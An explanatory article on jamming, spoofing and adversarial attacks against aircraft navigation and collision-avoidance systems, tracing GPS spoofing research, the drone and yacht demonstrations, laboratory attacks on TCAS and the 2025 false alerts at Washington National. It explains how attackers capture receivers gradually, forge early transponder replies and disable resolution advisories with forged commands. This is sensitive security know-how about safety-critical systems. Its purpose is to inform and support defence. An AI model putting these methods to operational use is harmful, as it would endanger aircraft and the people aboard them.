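# Jamming, spoofing and adversarial attacks on aircraft navigation and perception

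## How aircraft find their position and their surroundings

Aircraft navigation means finding where an aircraft is and guiding it along a route. Most of the information comes by radio from satellites, ground beacons and other aircraft. Onboard sensors also measure the aircraft's own motion, and developers are now adding cameras and software that interprets their images. An attacker can block a radio signal (jamming), replace it with a false one (spoofing), or alter a scene or an image so that the software misreads it (an adversarial attack).

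Engineers designed most of these radio systems to handle faults and noise, not forgery, so a receiver has many ways to detect a weak or broken signal but very few ways to establish who sent it. False satellite signals began to disrupt civil flights on a large scale in September 2023, according to *GPS Spoofing* (2024), a report by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators. Almost all of those signals came from military units near conflict zones, which use them against drones and guided weapons. OPSGROUP found no evidence that anyone was targeting airliners.

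### Position from timed signals

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a constellation of satellites that broadcast timed radio signals. Most aircraft use the American one, GPS. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work on the same principle.

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive. The European Space Agency's *An intuitive approach to the GNSS positioning* (2011) explains the idea with a lighthouse that emits a sound every ten minutes. A sailor whose clock agrees with the lighthouse's hears the sound 20 seconds after it was emitted. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the ship is 6.8 kilometres away, somewhere on a circle of that radius. A second lighthouse narrows the ship's position to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which point is right. In satellite navigation, satellites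 replace the lighthouses, and each one broadcasts data about its orbit, which the receiver uses to compute where the satellite was when it sent the signal.

Measuring the range to a satellite accurately is difficult because the satellite carries an atomic clock, stable to about one part in ten trillion or better, while the receiver has a cheap quartz clock, stable to about one part in a billion. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver clock that is wrong by one microsecond shifts every measured range by 300 metres. A clock that runs fast by one part in a billion gains a microsecond in about 17 minutes.

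Engineers call the measured distance a pseudorange, because it contains this clock error:

R = ρ + c·δt + ε

Here R is the measured range, ρ the true distance, c the speed of light and δt the error of the receiver's clock. The last term, ε, covers the other errors, such as the signal's delay in the upper atmosphere.

At any one moment δt has the same value in every pseudorange, and so the receiver can solve for it along with its position. That makes four unknowns: three coordinates x, y and z, and the clock error. Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, a page from a university course on GPS, accordingly sets out four simultaneous equations, one for each satellite. Without the smaller errors, the equation for satellite i at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is:

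Rᵢ = √((xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²) + c·δt

Three satellites would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock, but a fourth lets it correct the error of an inexpensive one. The four equations have two solutions, but for a receiver near the ground, one of them is far out in space. The calculation also gives very accurate time, which many aircraft use to set their clocks. A false signal can therefore give an aircraft the wrong time and date as well as the wrong position.

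### Why a ground transmitter can overpower a satellite

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth, and little of their power reaches an aircraft. The US government's *2020 SPS performance standard*, which sets out what civil users can expect from GPS, gives a minimum received power of −158.5 decibel-watts, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, for the basic civil signal. Kriezis, Chen and colleagues point out in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* that this is less than the thermal noise at the receiver.

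A receiver can find a satellite's signal in the noise because each satellite repeats its own code, a fixed pattern of 1,023 elements that lasts one millisecond. The receiver slides a stored copy of the pattern along the incoming signal until the two match, and the position of the match gives the arrival time. The receiver must have the code in advance, so the civil codes are public, and the basic civil GPS signal contains nothing to prove that a satellite sent it.

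Radio power falls with the square of the distance, and a transmitter 200 kilometres from an aircraft is about a hundred times closer than a satellite. With similar antennas, each watt from that transmitter therefore arrives about ten thousand times stronger than a watt from the satellite. These signals also travel in straight lines, so an airliner at cruising height is within reach of many more transmitters than a car is. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) makes this point in presenting new guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

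### Jamming, spoofing and meaconing

Jamming means transmitting noise or interference so that a receiver loses the real signal. Spoofing means transmitting false signals that a receiver accepts as real, so that it computes a false result. In the FAA's definitions, which the RNT Foundation reproduces, only a spoofing signal mimics a satellite signal.

A jammed receiver usually stops giving a position, and the crew often gets an alert. A spoofed receiver keeps giving a position. Current aircraft have no specific alert for spoofing, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers. CANSO also warns that counterfeit signals cause trouble at power levels far below the interference that aviation receivers must tolerate, because they resemble genuine ones.

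Meaconing means rebroadcasting real satellite signals. A meaconer, or GNSS repeater, receives them with one antenna, amplifies them and transmits them from another. *Characterization of the Multipath Situation Under Meaconing* (2026), a paper in the journal of the US Institute of Navigation, attributes the late arrival of these signals to the device's processing time and the extra distance they travel.

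If a repeater, or meaconer, stands 30 kilometres from an aircraft, every signal it rebroadcasts travels the same last 30 kilometres, so every pseudorange grows by the same amount, equivalent to 100 microseconds. A receiver clock error also adds equally to every pseudorange, so the receiver's calculation assigns the increase to δt. *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* explains that the receiver therefore computes the position of the repeater's receiving antenna and a time slightly behind the true time. It adds that a meaconer can deceive even a military receiver that uses encrypted signals, because it copies them without needing the key. Cryptographic proof that a satellite produced a message therefore does not show that the message came directly from the satellite.

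### What RAIM can and cannot detect

Satellites sometimes fail and broadcast wrong data, and according to the FAA's *ENR 4.1 Navigation Aids*, a reference chapter for pilots, ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct the fault. Aircraft receivers therefore run their own check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which tests whether the satellite measurements agree with each other.

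The check needs more than the four satellites required to fix a position. With five, the receiver can detect a fault, and with six it can identify the faulty satellite and exclude it. The aircraft's barometric altimeter, which derives height from air pressure, can replace one of the satellites. After computing a position, the receiver calculates what each pseudorange should be from that position. The difference between the measured and expected values is the residual. If all the residuals are small, the measurements are consistent with one another.

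Suppose a receiver tracks six satellites, and the range from one is a kilometre too long. The receiver computes six trial positions, leaving out a different satellite each time. The five trials that include the bad range usually show large residuals, while the measurements in the sixth agree. The method assumes that only one satellite is faulty at a time, because several independent failures at once are too unlikely to matter. ESA describes this assumption as usual in civil aviation.

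Spoofing breaks that assumption. If a transmitter sends a complete set of false signals that all correspond to one false position and one false clock error, the equations have a good solution at the false position. The residuals are small and stay small whichever satellite the receiver leaves out. Psiaki and Humphreys call such signals self-consistent, and a simple meaconer's signals are self-consistent too. RAIM offers some protection against cruder spoofing, in which one or two false signals disagree with many real ones, but OPSGROUP stresses that it was not designed to detect spoofing.

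### The other instruments

An inertial reference system (IRS) needs no outside signal. Its gyroscopes measure rotation and its accelerometers measure changes in speed. The system uses these measurements to calculate the aircraft's position from a known starting point. Because each position is calculated from the one before, small sensor errors accumulate into a growing error that pilots call drift. Unlike the other instruments on board, an IRS can't be deceived by forged radio signals, because it measures the aircraft's own motion. However, some aircraft carry a hybrid IRS, which corrects drift using satellite positions, and CANSO lists it among the systems that GPS spoofing can affect.

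Ground radio aids are older than satellite navigation and remain in service. A VOR (VHF omnidirectional range) is a beacon that gives an aircraft its bearing from the station, generally to within one degree. The receiver finds the bearing by comparing two parts of the signal whose phase difference changes with direction.

With distance measuring equipment (DME), an aircraft sends a pair of pulses to a ground station, the station replies with another pair, and the round-trip time gives the distance between them. This is the straight-line distance, so an aircraft ten kilometres directly above a station gets a reading of ten kilometres, not zero.

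The instrument landing system (ILS) guides an aircraft to the runway with two radio beams. The localizer, at the far end of the runway, marks the centreline, and the glide slope transmitter, beside the near end, marks a descent path, normally at an angle of 3 degrees. Under one of the most demanding categories of approach, suitably equipped aircraft may land when visibility along the runway is as little as 150 feet (46 metres), which leaves the crew almost no outside view to check the beams against.

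VOR, DME and ILS stations transmit a short identifier in Morse code, which pilots use to confirm that they have tuned the right station. During maintenance, technicians may remove a VOR's identifier or replace it with the word "test". Anyone could copy the code, so it does not prove where the signal came from. The FAA cautions that some cockpit equipment does not decode a VOR's identifier and instead displays the one its database lists for that station.

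The flight management system (FMS) is a computer that stores the planned route, combines satellite, inertial and ground-aid data into one position estimate, and guides the aircraft along the route. It can compare its sources and reject one that disagrees with the rest, but it cannot establish who transmitted a signal. The comparison also helps only while the sources are independent. If a hybrid IRS has already taken in a false satellite position, it may agree with the satellite receiver even though both are wrong.

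Aircraft detect each other mainly through transponders, radios that answer queries from radar stations and other aircraft. With automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft also regularly broadcasts its identity, altitude, speed and position without waiting for a query. It takes the position from GNSS. The messages include parity bits, extra digits that reveal transmission errors, but a forger can calculate these too, and ADS-B has no authentication. A genuine aircraft can also unknowingly broadcast a false position if someone is spoofing its GNSS receiver.

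The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) relies less on what other aircraft report. It sends queries to nearby transponders and times the replies. Longo, Ratto and colleagues, in *Unknown Target* (2026), give the range formula for the older type of transponder:

range = ½ · c · (ΔT − 3 µs)

ΔT is the time between query and reply, including the transponder's fixed processing delay of 3 microseconds. A reply after 63 microseconds means the other aircraft is 9 kilometres away. The reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and a direction-finding antenna measures its bearing with an error of up to 27 degrees.

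When a collision looks possible, TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, which only alerts the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend that pilots must follow at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction. Two aircraft with TCAS exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends. None of these messages is encrypted or authenticated, which Longo and colleagues attribute to the designers' focus on safety and reliability rather than security. As a result, pilots must follow commands that depend on replies whose sender TCAS cannot verify.

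A radio altimeter bounces a radio signal off the ground to measure the aircraft's height. Automatic landing systems depend on this measurement in the last seconds before touchdown, when a barometric altimeter is not precise enough. Unlike a satellite navigation receiver, a radio altimeter transmits its own signal, but the echo normally contains no cryptographic mark to show that it is a reflection of that signal.

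The terrain warning system alerts pilots when the aircraft seems about to hit the ground. Early versions used mainly the radio altimeter and could react only to ground that was already rising beneath the aircraft. Later versions also compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so they can warn of a mountain ahead. That position usually comes from GNSS. If it is false, the system can give a warning over flat ground or, more dangerously, place a real mountain in the wrong location.

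### Where learned components enter

Cameras and machine learning are taking over some of the work that pilots do by looking out of the window. A learned component is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming by hand. For runway detection, they train a neural network on labelled pictures until it can mark the edges or corners of a runway in a new image. The runway's size and location are on record, so the system can then use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to it without any radio signal.

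Taxiing uses a similar method. A neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line, and a steering program corrects any error in either.

An uncrewed aircraft uses its detect and avoid function to find other traffic and keep clear of it. The function detects aircraft that transmit through their transponder replies and ADS-B, and uses radar and cameras to find the rest, such as a glider with no transponder. A distant aircraft may fill only a few pixels of a camera image. Learned components can pick out those pixels, and in some designs they also choose the avoiding manoeuvre.

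Radio jamming does not affect a camera, and the camera's images can reveal that a satellite position is false. But light from a scene carries no cryptographic signature, so no cryptographic check can establish that a runway marking is genuine. An attacker can alter the marking, without touching the aircraft, to create an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learned component give a wrong answer.

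## 2001 to 2014: the first warnings and the first GPS spoofing demonstrations

In 2001, specialists knew that spoofing, or sending false signals, could deceive a civil GPS receiver. The Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), a US government study, described spoofing as harder than jamming and less likely, because a spoofer often targets a single user. The Volpe Center knew of no existing spoofing device, although military tests had reportedly deceived some civil receivers. Over the next 12 years, university researchers built such a device and used it to push a small helicopter drone and a yacht off course.

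### The Volpe report

The study grew out of a plan to make American aviation depend on GPS alone. In 1996 the FAA published a timeline for phasing out all its other navigation aids by 2010. A presidential commission on critical infrastructure called this plan a serious vulnerability in 1997, and in 1998 the White House ordered the Department of Transportation to assess the risk. The department gave the work to its own research centre, the Volpe Center. Security concerns delayed publication for many months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001), and the report came out on 10 September 2001.

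An earlier FAA-funded study by Johns Hopkins University had concluded that GPS and its supporting systems could be the only navigation equipment on an aircraft. The Volpe Center agreed with most of the study's technical findings but rejected that conclusion. Its reasons included the risk of long outages, the possibility of counterfeit signals, and reports that jammed receivers had given badly wrong positions without detecting the error.

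In one laboratory test, engineers jammed a receiver certified for aviation. The receiver was off by as much as 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) before it lost the signal and displayed a warning. Ten seconds later, with the jamming still on, the warning cleared, and for about 20 seconds the receiver gave positions that were off by 2,000 feet. That error was within the limits for the phases of flight the receiver was set to, so it would not have endangered an aircraft in cruise, but the test showed that even certified equipment could present a false position as valid.

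The Volpe Center recommended backups for every use of GPS where failure could threaten lives. It asked the government to compare the options, including ground beacons, inertial systems and Loran-C, an older long-range radio navigation system. It also wanted users to learn to recognise GPS failures and practise switching to a backup. Its advice on spoofing was more tentative, because it knew of no practical defence. It asked the Department of Transportation to work with the military on protection for civil users, "should the need arise", and to find out what signs of spoofing a receiver could detect.

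### Taking over a receiver

In 2002 two security researchers, Warner and Johnston, spoofed a civil receiver with a GPS signal simulator, an instrument that manufacturers use for testing. A simulator is not synchronised with the real satellites, so its signals usually make the receiver lose its lock or make its clock jump. A receiver could easily check for either. Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008) asked four makers of high-quality receivers about spoofing for *Assessing the Spoofing Threat*. All four knew of the weakness, but they doubted that the threat was serious and none had added even a basic check. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, recalled in Inside GNSS's *The GPS Dot and its Discontents* that people used to ask who would want to use a spoofer.

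Humphreys and colleagues built a portable spoofer to find out how hard a less obvious attack would be. The parts were all commercially available and cost about $1,500, but the software was harder to produce. Three experienced developers each spent about a week adding the spoofing functions to a receiver program that had already taken hundreds of hours to write.

The device exploits the way a receiver tracks a satellite. Once the receiver has matched its stored code to the incoming signal, it stops searching and makes small, continuous corrections to keep the match as the satellite and the receiver move.

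The spoofer first receives the real satellite signals to determine the time and its own position. It then transmits a faint copy of each signal, timed to reach the target's antenna together with the real one. Because the real and false signals overlap, the receiver detects nothing unusual. As the copy grows stronger, the receiver begins to track it instead of the satellite's signal. The spoofer can then gradually shift the copy's timing, which changes the measured distance to the satellite. If it shifts all the copies consistently, the computed position moves smoothly away from the true one. The receiver never loses its signal, and the measurements still agree with each other, so they pass the RAIM check.

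US rules prohibit unauthorised transmissions on GPS frequencies, so the team first demonstrated the method in software. They recorded real signals from six satellites, mixed in counterfeits and fed the result to a second receiver. Capturing one satellite's signal took about 30 seconds. Later laboratory tests used cables or shielded enclosures. *Straight Talk on Anti-Spoofing*, by Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys, reports that no civil receiver the Texas laboratory had tested by early 2012 resisted the attack.

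The Texas team estimated in 2012 that only a little over 100 university researchers worldwide could build a comparable device from scratch, given a year. But Humphreys recalled a warning from Logan Scott, a specialist in satellite navigation security, that people would have little difficulty running a downloaded copy of the software, even though it was difficult to write.

### Targeted and broadcast spoofing

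The 2008 device was designed for targeted spoofing, in which the attacker matches the real signals at one antenna. The attacker needs to know that antenna's position and speed accurately, so OPSGROUP considers the method easiest against a stationary receiver. At any other antenna, the real and false signals arrive with different timing, so the takeover is not seamless.

In broadcast spoofing, a transmitter drowns out the real signals with noise and sends stronger false ones, without trying to match the two. When a receiver searches again, it finds only the false signals. One transmitter can affect every vulnerable receiver within range, and many aircraft may all compute that they are at the same distant airport. This attack is far easier to notice than one that matches the real signals, because the position may jump by hundreds of kilometres and the receiver often loses its signal first.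 According to OPSGROUP, this is the kind of spoofing that airliners were encountering near conflict zones in 2024.

### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, which made its autopilot head for its home base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, Iran then sent it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead.

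In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) call the Iranian claims highly questionable. The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to forge. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed those signals and forged the civil ones, but this would have worked only if the drone was designed to fall back on civil GPS. The main evidence for spoofing is therefore the engineer's statement. The damage was mostly to the undercarriage, which fits a rough landing but does not show why the drone came down.

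### The White Sands test

The claim raised the question of whether anyone could capture a drone that used only civil GPS. Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security were sceptical, according to Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). The department invited the Texas team to try at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012.

The target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long, similar to those police forces used. It combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetic sensor and miniature inertial sensors. The autopilot kept it hovering about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away.

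The false signals captured the GPS receiver immediately. When the team made the receiver report a drift in one direction, the autopilot flew the helicopter in the opposite direction to correct it. For an autopilot that holds its computed position at the commanded point, the effect is:

true position = commanded position − false offset

If the receiver computes a position ten metres east of the helicopter's real position, the autopilot moves the helicopter ten metres west. The computed position then matches the intended one.

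The altimeter did not prevent spoofing from affecting the helicopter's height. The autopilot ignored GPS height, but it used GPS vertical speed to predict the helicopter's height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. In the last three demonstrations, the team simulated a climb with false GPS signals, and the helicopter dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to stop it from going out of control.

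The team had control only for short periods. To steer precisely, an attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that an attacker could crash a drone this way without difficulty but would find it hard to control one precisely.

They also wrote that the Hornet Mini was in its normal configuration, as sold. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reported that the drone's mode for flying without GPS was off because the testers wanted a drone that relied on GPS. The test therefore did not show how well that mode would have worked. The mode would have helped only if the drone or its operator had detected a reason to use it, and a spoofed receiver still appears to work normally.

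A month later Humphreys testified about the test to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Congress had recently told the government to plan for civil drones in national airspace by 2015, and the Texas team wanted a rule requiring non-recreational drones above 18 pounds (8 kilograms) to have navigation systems that resist spoofing.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) developed a more general analysis in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They defined a drone as captured when the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity. Capture does not give the attacker full control of the drone's real movement, which also depends on how the autopilot responds to the false estimates. Kerns and colleagues found that a captured drone could potentially fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm.

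Noh (2019), who studied how to divert hostile drones safely, called the drone model in that analysis simplistic. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022) examined the control problem on commercial drones in a closed chamber, using false signals that an operator could adjust during flight.

### The yacht White Rose of Drachs

In June 2013 the Texas team tested spoofing on a crewed vessel. The White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht, was about 30 miles off the Italian coast, sailing from Monaco to Rhodes, according to UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*. The spoofer transmitted from the upper deck towards the GPS antennas above the bridge, so the signals travelled less than the length of the ship.

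Bhatti and Humphreys describe the spoofing of the yacht in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The captain steered to keep the displayed position within 200 metres of a planned line. The spoofer made that position drift sideways at half a metre per second, as an ocean current might, and each correction the captain made took the yacht itself further off the line in the other direction. At that rate a ship is 200 metres off course after about seven minutes. The team then used a faster drift until the yacht was about 700 metres off the line, and let it continue parallel to its planned route.

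No alarm sounded, and the electronic chart showed the ship moving in a straight line, although the people on board could feel it turn and its wake was visibly curved.

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a detector that compared GPS with the ship's compass and estimated speed. It missed the slow drift but caught the fast one in time in four of five runs. The slow drift was hard to detect because a ship's compass and speed log measure its movement through the water. Only an outside reference such as GPS or a landmark can show whether the water itself is moving.

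The captain had agreed to the experiment, and the equipment was metres from the antennas. The test therefore did not show whether someone could spoof a ship's GPS from a distance, or whether an unsuspecting crew would have investigated the turn.

### What the tests meant for airliners

Humphreys said that the yacht result also applied to aircraft, since autopilots partly control them. Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops* went further, stating that the team had proved that planes could be hijacked. The yacht test involved no planes, and the only aircraft at White Sands was a drone weighing about 4.5 kilograms.

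There is little public evidence on crewed aircraft. The Volpe Center cited reports that a group of military helicopters had ignored obvious landmarks and followed an inaccurate GPS receiver, even though the soldiers knew that GPS disruption was possible. The episode is evidence of how crews behave, but Volpe attributes it to disruption in general, not specifically to spoofing. More recently, researchers have been able to test equipment against live spoofing signals outdoors at Norway's Jammertest. Liu and Papadimitratos tested Android phones there in 2024 for *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025). Their results cannot be applied directly to an airliner, which has different receivers and antennas and can compare its GPS position with an inertial system.

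The reply to these demonstrations was that airliners had inertial systems and pilots. Inertial systems were a strong defence against a slow, targeted attack. An inertial reference system (IRS) senses the aircraft's actual movement, including any caused by wind, so an attacker could not pass off a false drift as wind, as the Texas team had passed one off as a current. To go unnoticed, the false drift would have to stay within the expected error of the IRS.

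Humphreys and colleagues estimated in 2008 that a receiver with a stable clock and a good inertial unit could withstand their spoofer for several hours, although a patient attacker would eventually succeed. If the navigation computer tolerated a disagreement between the satellite and inertial positions that grew by one kilometre per hour, the attacker would need three hours to move the computed position by three kilometres, but an airliner flies out of range of a single ground transmitter in about an hour. The attacker would also have to match the real signals to within metres at the antenna of an aircraft moving at 250 metres per second. A hybrid inertial reference system is a weaker safeguard because it takes in satellite positions.

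Pilots can help only if something makes them doubt the displayed position. On the yacht, the captain's own steering took the ship off course.

The reply also assumed an attacker who wanted to lead one aircraft off its route unnoticed. The broadcast spoofing that later disrupted airliners caused failures in many aircraft systems without anyone trying to steer the aircraft.

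## 2012 to 2026: false aircraft signals and false collision alerts

While the Texas experiments gave a vehicle a false position for itself, other researchers forged the signals that show an aircraft what is nearby. In *Ghost in the Air(Traffic)* (2012), Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon used a software-defined radio, an inexpensive transmitter controlled by a computer program, to send ADS-B messages for a nonexistent aircraft. A commercial receiver accepted them. Matthias Schäfer, Vincent Lenders and Ivan Martinovic tested a wider set of ADS-B attacks in 2013, including one that floods a receiver with false aircraft.

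The usual response was that controllers can check ADS-B messages against radar. Primary radar detects echoes from an aircraft's body, and secondary radar queries its transponder. An aircraft that exists only as ADS-B messages produces neither an echo nor a transponder reply.

Multilateration is another check. Several ground stations with synchronised clocks record when the same message arrives. For two stations at distances d₁ and d₂ from the transmitter, the arrival times t₁ and t₂ satisfy:

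c · (t₁ − t₂) = d₁ − d₂

Suppose a message gives a position 30 kilometres from station A and 50 kilometres from station B. It should reach A about 67 microseconds before B. If the transmitter is really 40 kilometres from A and 10 from B, the message reaches B first, by 100 microseconds. The sender can write any position into the message, but one transmitter broadcasting to all the stations cannot make the arrival times match that position. Longo and colleagues cite a related method that located ground-based ADS-B forgers to within about 145 metres. These checks work only where there are enough ground stations, and an aircraft with a single receiver can't perform them.

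### Why TCAS was harder to deceive

TCAS calculates range from the time a reply takes to arrive, minus the other transponder's fixed delay, so it does not need to rely on a reported position. That delay is 3 microseconds for older Mode C transponders, which report only altitude, and 128 microseconds for Mode S transponders, which have individual addresses. Each microsecond of error changes the range by about 150 metres. An attacker can easily make a false aircraft seem farther away than the transmitter by replying late, but must reply sooner than a real transponder would to make it seem closer.

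With Mode S, a forger has less than 128 microseconds to receive a query, decode it and send a suitable answer, and must do this repeatedly with timing errors well below a microsecond. Ordinary computers are too slow for this, and their timing is too irregular. Several researchers had tried the attack or tested it in simulators, but none had made it work against a certified TCAS unit.

An attacker at a fixed site can't change the direction the signal comes from, but bearing gives less protection because TCAS II does not use it to decide on a vertical manoeuvre. The system uses altitude, range and closing speed to estimate how soon two aircraft will meet. The time threshold for a resolution advisory rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. Below about 1,000 feet (300 metres), TCAS gives only traffic advisories.

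### The 2024 laboratory attacks

Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the first working radio attacks on TCAS in *On a Collision Course*. They connected a certified TCAS unit to a cockpit display, a control panel and a simulator that supplied flight data, so the unit behaved as if it were airborne. They placed its antennas inside a shielded enclosure to keep the false signals from reaching real aircraft. For the attacks, they used a commercial software-defined radio and a powerful computer, equipment of a kind they priced at about $10,000. Their main advance was software written for speed, whereas earlier teams had used general-purpose radio programs.

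In one attack that created false aircraft, the attacking system could reliably reply about 28 microseconds early, enough to make an aircraft appear at zero range when the transmitter was up to 4.2 kilometres away. Faster computers could extend this distance, up to about 19 kilometres if replies took no processing time.

In 25 runs, the team simulated an aircraft approaching from 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) at 100 knots. Its displayed distance had a median error of about 125 metres. Traffic advisories came at around 1,500 metres and resolution advisories at around 800 metres. In another 200 runs, with a stationary false aircraft very close by, a resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear. An airliner cruising at 950 kilometres per hour covers 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, which gave the attack roughly an 80% chance of success. An aircraft approaching to land at 80 metres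 per second is exposed for more than 50 seconds over the same distance.

The other attack disabled resolution advisories. TCAS accepts a command from ground stations to lower its sensitivity, which controllers can use where closely spaced approaches cause needless alerts. The command has no authentication, and the team used a forged one to switch the unit to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. This worked every time and needed no precise timing. Pilots facing a real collision would still get a warning, but no command to climb or descend. The display did show the change of mode.

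The attack was easier in the enclosure than it would be outdoors, where an attacker would have to separate the target's queries from those of many other aircraft, transmit with enough power and know where the target was. But the weaknesses are in the standard, so they are not specific to one product. Garmin, the tested unit's maker, recognised this, and the manufacturers that responded saw no need to act themselves.

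### The January 2025 advisory

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published an advisory on both attacks, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, on 21 January. CISA judged them "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" because they required very specific conditions, and it knew of no real attack. It offered no mitigation for false aircraft but advised operators to prevent the disabling attack by installing a newer transponder or ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II.

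The agency also described the weaknesses as "not exploitable remotely", but an attacker would not have to board the aircraft. In its severity scores, CISA classed both as attacks from an adjacent network, which here means within radio range. CISA called both attacks highly complex, but its score for the disabling attack lists the complexity as low, which agrees better with the laboratory result. It rated the disabling attack 8.2 out of 10 for severity and the false-aircraft attack 6.1.

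### Washington National, 1 March 2025

Less than six weeks later, false collision alerts disrupted flights into Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. On 29 January a military helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people.

In *Unknown Target*, Longo and colleagues reconstructed the events from recorded radio calls and public ADS-B data. The alerts began just before 6:10 a.m. local time on 1 March and continued for three hours. They affected ten aircraft approaching runway 19 along the Potomac River. Eight crews reported resolution advisories and two reported only traffic advisories. Three of those eight crews abandoned the landing and went around.

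The crews received TCAS commands to descend. Two crews reported being at about 1,200 feet (370 metres), not far above the height at which TCAS stops giving such commands. According to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025), one crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us". No crew saw another aircraft, although at least two flights had clearance for a visual approach, which requires visibility of at least three miles. Controllers had no radar return from another aircraft either. OPSGROUP reported that the crews followed the correct procedures and that no aircraft came too close to another.

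During a resolution advisory, an aircraft broadcasts details of the threat. The eight aircraft sent 110 of these messages, all describing an intruder with an old Mode C transponder. Its reported altitude was 2,300 feet in all but four messages, and the median range was 370 metres. Most bearings put it ahead and slightly to the left. Transponders report altitude based on a standard air pressure, so 2,300 feet corresponded to about 1,950 feet on the pilots' altimeters that morning.

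Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, reached similar findings for Aireon, a company that collects ADS-B data by satellite. They reported that the area normally had fewer than three resolution advisories a month. The constant altitude ruled out a common fault in which TCAS mistakes its own aircraft for another, but they could not determine whether the intruder was in the air or was a transmitter on the ground.

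### Counter-drone equipment or a false-aircraft attack?

At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in the band TCAS uses, despite an earlier FAA warning. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025). The Secret Service told FLYING that it had not tested any drone system in the capital region on the day of the alerts.

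Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on the House transportation and homeland security committees, described the FAA's findings in a letter dated 14 April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The FAA had told committee staff that it had analysed radio signals and traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without notice.

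Larsen and Thompson asked whether the agency had been testing the equipment or responding to a possible drone. If it was responding to a drone, its denial of testing could be true even though its equipment caused the alerts. In their letter, they count ten resolution advisories in the first week of March, some on Coast Guard aircraft, while the reconstruction includes eight aircraft on one morning.

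Longo and colleagues describe the same events as consistent with a deliberate cyberattack. They first ruled out faulty equipment, because the affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021. They then drew a circle around each aircraft with a radius equal to the reported range. A stationary transponder with the normal delay would lie where all the circles crossed, but they had no common point, so either the intruder was flying along with each aircraft in turn or the reported range was false. Pilots should have seen a real aircraft that close, and a drone would have needed to keep pace at about 80 metres per second while holding a constant altitude. The remaining explanation was a ground transmitter whose replies arrived early.

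A Mode C forger has far less time to reply, because the standard delay is only 3 microseconds. The team found that the format of the old queries allows an earlier reply than this delay suggests, and tested this with a purpose-built device in a shielded enclosure. The device reduced the apparent range by about 1.9 kilometres on average, so a transmitter roughly two kilometres from an aircraft could have produced the short ranges seen at Washington. The hardware cost about $25,000, but the design used less than 5% of the main chip's logic, so cheaper hardware would probably work. The test showed that such an attack was possible but did not establish whether anyone had carried one out.

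Both accounts point to a transmitter on the ground, so they agree more than the word "cyberattack" suggests. Longo and colleagues consider government counter-drone equipment a plausible source. They suggest it could inject false traffic to keep aircraft out of protected airspace.

The main disagreement is about what the equipment transmitted and why. Cruz called the effect inadvertent, and the FAA's account involves signals outside the approved limits. Ordinary interference would tend to hide real replies, so it does not easily explain an intruder that held one altitude for three hours and stayed close to a succession of moving aircraft. Mode C has no error check, so stray pulses can pass for a reply, but they would have to keep arriving at the right moment after each aircraft's queries. A device that answered the queries, whether by design or by mistake, is therefore a more likely explanation,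 but the data do not show what its operator intended.

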